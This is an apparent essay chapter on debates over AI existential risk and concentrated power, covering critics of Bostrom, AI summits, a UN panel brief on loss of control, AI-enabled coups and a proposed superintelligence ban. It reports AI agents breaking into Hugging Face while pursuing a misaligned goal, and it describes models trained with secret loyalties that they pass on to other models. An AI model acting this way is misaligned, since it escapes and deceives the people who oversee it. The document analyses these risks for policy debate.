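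A narrow definition can leave out some disasters without belittling them. A doctor who reserves "pandemic" for diseases that cross continents can still take local epidemics seriously. But Bostrom also used his definition to rank disasters. In the same 2002 paper, he called the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. On that ranking, an AI surveillance system that helped a government wipe out a minority of two million people would matter less than a tiny change in the chance of extinction.

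In the book's chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods (2021) also object to using intelligence as the measure of value. They draw on the theorist Claire Colebrook, who argues that ranking lives by intelligence has long helped people justify violence against those they considered less intelligent. They also complain that Bostrom uses the word "existential" without the existentialist philosophy behind it. For existentialists such as Simone de Beauvoir, being mortal and dependent on others is part of what makes care possible, whereas Bostrom treats mortality as a defect to remove through technology. Schuster and Woods would rather reduce risk through consent, cooperation and sharing the planet.

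However, much of this applies to Bostrom and not to people who simply don't want AI to kill anyone. Woods nearly concedes this in The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, where he says that the book concentrates on the field's early model and that many people now do ordinary policy work on future threats without it. Schuster and Woods also share part of the fear, warning that technologies for remaking human life "may evolve beyond human control" and that people might then be unable to reverse the changes. They say mutual care helped many people through COVID-19, but it could not help after a catastrophe that left no survivors.

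The history of colonisation can even support the case for worrying about AI. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, used the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro to argue that a small group with modest advantages in technology and strategy can take over a much larger society. Peoples who have been conquered this way might reasonably find AI takeover easier to imagine than people without that history. The philosopher Kyle Whyte, whom Woods cites, makes the related point that Indigenous people have lived with the end of their worlds for centuries, while settlers have only recently begun to fear the end of theirs.

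In *The Apocalypse from Below*, Davidson (2024) accepts that warnings of disaster can pass off the fears of prosperous people as everyone's. But he defends such warnings when they come from the oppressed, because they can make a group's political situation clearer to its members and open up new possibilities. He argues that apocalyptic visions from the powerful don't do this. By that test, a warning from the head of an AI laboratory deserves suspicion, while one from a Kenyan who labels training data for a few dollars an hour may not. But the test can't establish whether AI is dangerous, and the executive could be right about that and the data worker wrong.

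### Fears outside the West

The simplest reply to the critics is that extinction would kill Nigerians and Peruvians along with everyone else. That gives them a reason to care about it, but not necessarily to put it first. About one child in ten in Nigeria dies before the age of five, compared with fewer than one in 400 in Japan. A Nigerian and a Japanese minister could agree that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and still sensibly spend their next billion dollars differently, because the Nigerian minister can do much more to reduce malaria than to influence an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

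A stronger reply is that people outside the West have voiced the same fears. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. That September, a Chinese government standards committee wrote in a safety framework that people could not rule out AI one day seeking power and trying to take control from humans. In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that nobody could press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes worked. Singapore planned to host a second international exchange on AI safety research in 2026, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

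This evidence refutes the idea that only Westerners fear losing control of AI. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because an American nonprofit helped to organise the Beijing meeting and the scientists on both sides read each other's papers. Chinese officials can also acknowledge the danger without making it their top priority, and their policy still puts more weight on using AI. Vice-premiers and Turing Award winners are also not the oppressed people Davidson refers to, so including them makes the field more international but not much more representative.

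Surveys of the public find more wariness of AI in rich countries on the whole, though Brazil and South Korea are exceptions. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether AI made them more concerned or more excited. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil, but only 16 per cent were in South Korea. A 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG the same year found that roughly three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones. Neither result measures concern about extinction. People who worry about AI may be thinking of their jobs, and those who trust it to translate a letter may still not want it to run an army.

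### Does wider participation change the ranking?

If North Atlantic researchers have imposed their priorities on everyone else, those priorities should change when more countries take part, and the AI summits look like a good test of this.

| Summit | Host | Who endorsed the final text | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU | Serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models |
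| Paris, February 2025 | France | About 60 countries, without the US or Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Access to AI, skills and economic growth |

The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) covers seven subjects. Six are about spreading AI's benefits or making it cheaper to run: shared computing resources, growth, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. The seventh is secure and trusted AI, for which it recommends voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), written when 86 countries had endorsed the text, found no concrete commitments in it.

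Rich countries were losing interest in catastrophe for their own reasons, probably including the desire to win the AI race. Its disappearance from the agenda as more countries attended therefore supports the critics less than it first appears. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley text, 26 also endorsed New Delhi's (Nigeria and Türkiye are the exceptions), so the same governments, including the British and American ones, backed both sets of priorities within 27 months. The change had already begun in Paris, under a Western host. The network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name without adding many members, and London and Washington had by then removed the word from the names of their own institutes.

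The work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggests otherwise. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the seven areas that the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covered, from agriculture and the economy to child safety and human rights. The Express Tribune still focused its headline on catastrophe, in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Then, in September, the panel chose loss of control for its first thematic brief. Its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes the Hugging Face break-in as a case in which a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty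 about one as a sign that AI agents would stay controllable.

One panel in one year can't settle the question. Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and he also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the two bodies aren't independent. The break-in also gave the panel an obvious subject. With other chairs and without the break-in, it might have begun with jobs. Still, 40 experts from every region looked at the evidence and didn't dismiss loss of control as a Californian obsession. So far, hosts and events seem to have shaped the agenda more than the number of countries taking part.

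Wider membership also hasn't satisfied people who worry about corporate power. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, approves of a line in the July report that blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. But he argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who make those decisions, even more than the earlier OECD and EU definitions did. A definition of a technology doesn't have to name its makers, since laws can assign responsibility separately. But he has a point that officials copy definitions into laws, and a panel with members from every continent can still describe AI without acknowledging that people built it.

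### Who would be in charge?

Two treaties might prevent the same AI disaster but differ in whether they keep the same countries on top. Freezing every country's stock of AI chips would lock in the present hierarchy. On Epoch's figures, the United States would keep about three-quarters of the large clusters, and most countries would have none. If a treaty instead banned training any model more capable than today's best, it would at first restrict almost nobody except American and Chinese companies, and other countries could catch up as far as the limit.

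Critics have most reason to fear the precedent of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament but still have them, while the other members promised never to acquire any. A ban on advanced AI could go the same way if the leading countries exempted their own armed forces. Enforcement would be unequal under almost any treaty, because the states able to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, as Yudkowsky would allow, are mostly those that are already powerful.

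Schuster gives a smaller example on The Good Robot. He heard a well-known scholar of existential risk discuss making volcanoes erupt to cool the planet. The scholar didn't mention asking the people who live beside the volcanoes, many of whom are Indigenous. A remedy can benefit the world on average and still ruin an island, and someone designing it in Oxford may not think to ask the people who live there.

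However, not all countries outside the North Atlantic want a different order. NDTV's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica to Boost AI, Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) reports that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of chips and AI, on the last day of its own summit. India apparently saw more to gain from improving its place in that supply chain than from staying out. Smaller countries have less to bargain with. The UN panel warned that a local failure of AI agents could spread across borders, so a hospital in Nairobi that relies on an American model has a stake in how well the developer tests it. The EU can make the developer hand over its test results because the developer wants to sell to 450 million Europeans. Kenya belongs to the network that discusses how to test models, but it has much less power to make developers submit them for testing.

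## Can AI risk be an argument against concentrated power?

Kenyan officials who can't require a developer to submit its model for testing have to rely on what other people say about it, and many of the best-informed people work, or used to work, for AI companies. As defenders of AI risk research often reply to critics, who gains from a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. But someone who can't check the evidence still has to decide how far to trust the warning, and the speaker's interests are relevant to that decision.

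### When a warning is evidence

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new kind of AI is catastrophically dangerous, then hears a warning from one of three people. The probabilities are invented.

| Who warns her | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Her estimate afterwards |
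|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who profits from alarm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| An academic with little at stake | 0.5 | 0.25 | 18% |
| An employee who loses money by speaking | 0.4 | 0.1 | 31% |

In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and the employee would warn in 40 of those. There would be no danger in the other 900, but the employee would still warn in 90 of them. So 40 of the 130 warnings would be correct, which gives the last figure of 31 per cent.

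If an executive would warn that AI is dangerous whatever the facts were, the warning shouldn't change our estimate of the risk. Critics therefore go too far if they treat a self-serving warning as a sign that the danger is imaginary. An investor's assurance that AI is safe shouldn't change the estimate either, if the investor would give it regardless of the facts.

Real executives are harder to place in the table, because some of what they ask for would cost them money. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on a Saturday in September the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development and put safety ahead of growth. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated* (Huamani, 2026) describes Dario Amodei's plan as the most detailed. Amodei wanted evaluators inside the companies, government regulation, and coordination that would eventually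 include authoritarian states. Other technology leaders resented the suggestion that companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

This is better evidence than a speech about how powerful the product is. But a company loses less in a coordinated slowdown than by slowing down alone, because its rivals slow down too and the leader may keep its lead. Holding back a profitable model while competitors carried on would be much stronger evidence.

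People who leave an AI company sometimes risk their own money to speak freely about it. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares. Leaving isn't always a financial sacrifice, though. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and now own part of one of its main rivals.

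Resignations also mislead because the public hears only from the people who resign loudly. In a company of 5,000 employees, if each has a one in 1,000 chance of quitting in alarm this year even when there is nothing to fear, about five will quit. A single resignation is thus weak evidence of danger. Fifty would be stronger evidence, though not ten times as strong as five, because colleagues who read the same documents don't reach their conclusions independently.

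Academics fall somewhere in between. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, but a younger researcher may depend on funding from a donor who fears AI.

All of this matters less when outsiders can examine the evidence. People can accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without judging OpenAI's motives.

### Concentrated power as part of the risk

AI risk researchers were already writing about who controls AI in 2023, although some critics write as if they worried only about the technology itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published that year by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, includes concentration of power among the malicious uses of AI, alongside bioterrorism. The paper also warns that a government that kept AI in the hands of a trusted few to stop terrorists might become a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove.

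The fullest account of how a few people might use AI to seize power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit with close ties to effective altruism. They start from the fact that a coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. If AI does those jobs, a leader may no longer need to persuade anyone.

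| What makes a coup easier | How it might happen | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is openly loyal to one person | A president replaces soldiers and officials with systems that obey him | Government AI that refuses illegal orders, with no single official in control of it |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Someone at a developer trains a model to serve him, and it passes this on to models it helps to build | Outside audits of models and training, and strong security |
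| Exclusive access to the best AI | A laboratory's head uses a system nobody else has to plan, hack and design weapons | Sharing capabilities among several companies and branches of government |

The safeguards partly conflict. Whoever decides which orders a military model will refuse has some power over the army, which is close to what the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting. Sharing a dangerous capability more widely also gives more people the chance to steal or misuse it. Davidson and his co-authors don't propose giving it to everyone, so they need to say who can be trusted to check whom. Still, their safeguards would restrict presidents and AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings about AI only help the powerful.

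In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that could arise without anyone plotting it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and shopping, but also just by being hard to replace. If AI does the work more cheaply, the influence that comes from being hard to replace disappears, and the deliberate influence weakens.

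The argument is clearest for the economy. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If the economy tripled in size while labour's share fell to 20 per cent, workers would earn the same total as before, but companies would have less reason to make what they want because wages would be a smaller share of income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

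Each step would make sense for the company that took it. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't. Students would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, and the shortage of trained people would give companies another reason to use AI.

In the state, the main mechanism is taxation, because a government that relies on taxes from AI profits has little financial reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or represented. In culture, AI could replace people as artists and companions, and so shape what people believe and want. The systems also affect each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and persuasion, which makes it harder for voters to stop them.

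Dependence on citizens' labour isn't the only thing that keeps a government accountable. Norway earns a lot from oil and has remained a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. People would also still own the AI companies, at least at first, so power might pass to shareholders before it passed to machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen but think the account is incomplete, because owners who can't follow what their systems are doing may have only nominal control. They also admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

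A critic could accept nearly all the economics in *Gradual Disempowerment* and still object that it leaves out people's decisions. Directors dismiss workers, and laws let them, but the paper attributes this to "competitive pressure". Carrico made the same complaint about talk of technology generally. It applies here too, although *Gradual Disempowerment* helps to explain why a director with good intentions might make the same choice as everyone else.

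Worry about concentrated power is now common among specialists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 kinds of risk in three rounds of RAND's Delphi method, from September to November 2025. Power centralisation ranked fourth by expected severity over the next five years, scoring 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49.

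The experts who rated power centralisation gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and 11 per cent if they took practical precautions. The figure for misaligned AI with precautions was 9 per cent. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something less measurable, such as lasting authoritarian rule. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

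The percentages are opinions, and people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. Experts mostly rated only the risks they knew about, so different people scored different risks. The category also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is a different worry from a coup, and 79 per cent of the experts came from Europe or North America. But the study shows that many people who study AI risk think the owners of AI may be as dangerous as the technology.

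### Fearing both AI and capital

Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, complained that the left had mostly hated, mocked or ignored AI instead of engaging seriously with it. But some left-wing writers had already combined a fear of catastrophe with a critique of capitalism. In January 2024 the socialist magazine *Jacobin* published Garrison Lovely's essay "Can Humanity Survive AI?", which argued that the pursuit of profit pushes companies to release unsafe systems, whether the harm is discrimination today or extinction later. People who worry about either harm therefore have the same opponent, even if they dislike each other.

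Luke Kemp, who wrote *Democratising Risk* with Carla Cremer, has argued in articles and in his book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that a small number of armed forces, fossil fuel companies and technology companies produce most catastrophic risk. It is therefore misleading to say that humanity is endangering itself. The United States and Russia, for example, own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. Kemp's remedies include citizens' assemblies and limits on personal wealth.

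Kemp's account fits advanced AI well, since only a few companies can afford to build it. It fits climate change less well, because billions of people burn the fossil fuels that companies sell, and it would fit engineered pandemics badly if a small laboratory could start one. His account also reverses the usual complaint that fear of extinction protects the powerful, because if a few powerful groups create the danger, reducing it means restraining them.

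*The Gamble*, a 2026 essay by Krist WM published by the anti-capitalist group Plan C, draws on Marx to try to explain why executives warn about AI and keep building it. In its example, a baker named Sam buys a machine that lets his employee make 200 loaves a day instead of 100. Sam sells at the old price and keeps the extra profit until his rivals buy the same machine. Any baker without one then goes bankrupt. Each baker has to buy the next machine too, even if all of them would be better off without it.

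If AI companies are in Sam's position, an executive can sincerely fear the technology and still race to build it. Krist WM reports the charge that the warnings are self-serving but explains the race without it. This weakens a popular argument that executives can't believe their own warnings because they haven't stopped. Being in this position doesn't excuse them, since people also choose to enter the race, as Anthropic's founders did, and a company can ask for a law that would make everyone stop.

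Krist WM doesn't trust the state to pass such a law, because states compete too. Krist WM instead puts hope in mutual aid, such as the neighbourhood groups that delivered food during the pandemic. Such groups can feed people who have lost their jobs to AI, but they can't make a company stop training a model. Other critics of the companies have turned to the state for that.

### The campaign to ban superintelligence

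In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The statement mentioned lost freedom, economic obsolescence and disempowerment as well as extinction. Bengio and Hinton signed it, and so did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The second condition is the important one for the political economy critique, because even if every expert thought superintelligence was safe, the ban would stay in place until there was strong public support for developing it.

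Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill in September 2026. Sanders's office presented it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The United States would also seek agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

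Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said people shouldn't be playing such games with superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe. The bill would forbid what their employers are trying to build, so their warnings belong much nearer the bottom of the minister's table than the top.

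Sanders had already proposed a public wealth fund in June, funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. He therefore treats the danger of AI and the wealth of its owners as parts of one problem. Some of his critics share his concern about the danger. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others objected to a pause in the United States without an international agreement. Trump, who could veto the bill, told the United Nations that week that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

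The most detailed objection is about definitions. The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that one such trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can automate this research. If they can, the bill would make it a crime to develop, fund or even possess systems that companies already use, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

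This seems to be a fair reading of the bill. Sanders might accept the result, since he thinks present systems are already escaping control, but Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The main definition is also broad. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, though most people wouldn't call a machine superintelligent if it only matched humans.

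Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then does the same. He thinks some Republicans might support it. But Reason notes that the September bill mentions the term only once and never defines it, so the narrower bill would need its own definition.

### Who would enforce it?

A ban on concentrated private power still needs somebody strong enough to enforce it. The Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor advanced systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. For AI below the ban, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before release. These requirements amount to a licence, so they bring back the danger that officials will favour companies they know.

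The less computing power a dangerous system needs, the more intrusive enforcement would have to be. Suppose it takes 100,000 specialised chips today. Inspectors would have to watch a limited number of very large buildings, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But if better methods cut the requirement tenfold every two years, 1,000 chips would be enough after four years. Inspectors would then need access to ordinary companies and universities, and eventually the enforcement system might begin to look like the one Nick Bostrom imagined for home-made bombs.

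Kemp himself has warned of a "stomp reflex," in which governments respond to a threat by seizing emergency powers, which they may be slow to give back. Sanders's wealth fund could give the government a reason to regulate less. If the fund held AI companies' shares, the government would lose money whenever its regulators stopped a profitable product.

These are good reasons to design the authority carefully, but they don't show that power would be less concentrated without it. Without a ban or a regulator, a few executives whom the public can't vote out would still decide whether to build superintelligence. A department allowed to close a data centre but not to use the models inside it would also be less dangerous than a state that builds superintelligence for itself. Courts could review the department's orders, and Congress could make its powers expire unless renewed by a vote. These checks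 would offer little protection against a president who ignored the courts, which is one reason Davidson and his co-authors want several institutions to have some control over the technology.

### Resilience instead of a ban

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) think the argument gives too much attention to slowing the technology. Their paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sorts current views by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, and expect superintelligence to sweep through society by itself. Kapoor and colleagues say some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Others see the obstacles clearly but mainly want to protect existing professions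 and rules.

Kapoor and colleagues want to take seriously both what AI could do and what slows its use. If AI designs a promising drug, for example, clinical trials may still take years. Enthusiasts tend to forget this, while defenders of the status quo tend to accept the delay. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They expect capable models to be widely available, so they favour many kinds of defence. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these. For example, a hospital that can go back to paper records is safer against both a hostile hacker and a runaway AI agent.

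Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), argued that trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands would concentrate the market and create single points of failure, whereas resilience spreads protection across many institutions. Resilience therefore avoids much of the problem with bans and licences, but it still needs public money and rules, since few hospitals will pay for backup systems they hope never to use.

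Risk researchers' replies to the 2025 essay also apply to the newer one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but people's motives for believing a claim don't show that it is false, whether the claim comes from Narayanan and Kapoor or from people who fear AI. A better reply is that AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals and courts to adopt it. If that produces much stronger systems within a few years, the danger could arrive before the slower institutions have changed.

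The evidence on this is mixed. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic covered only well-specified tasks. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones, and report that in their test, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by advanced AI agents. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which could settle part of the disagreement. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so they could support a temporary pause without giving up their main argument, provided somebody used the time to reform institutions.

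*Gradual Disempowerment* raises a harder problem for reformers. An agency that uses AI to approve drugs or decide benefit claims in a day instead of a year may serve people much better. It will also employ fewer officials who could object to a bad order, and its managers may find its decisions harder to understand. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people, reformers would have to decide which jobs should stay with humans even where AI does them better.
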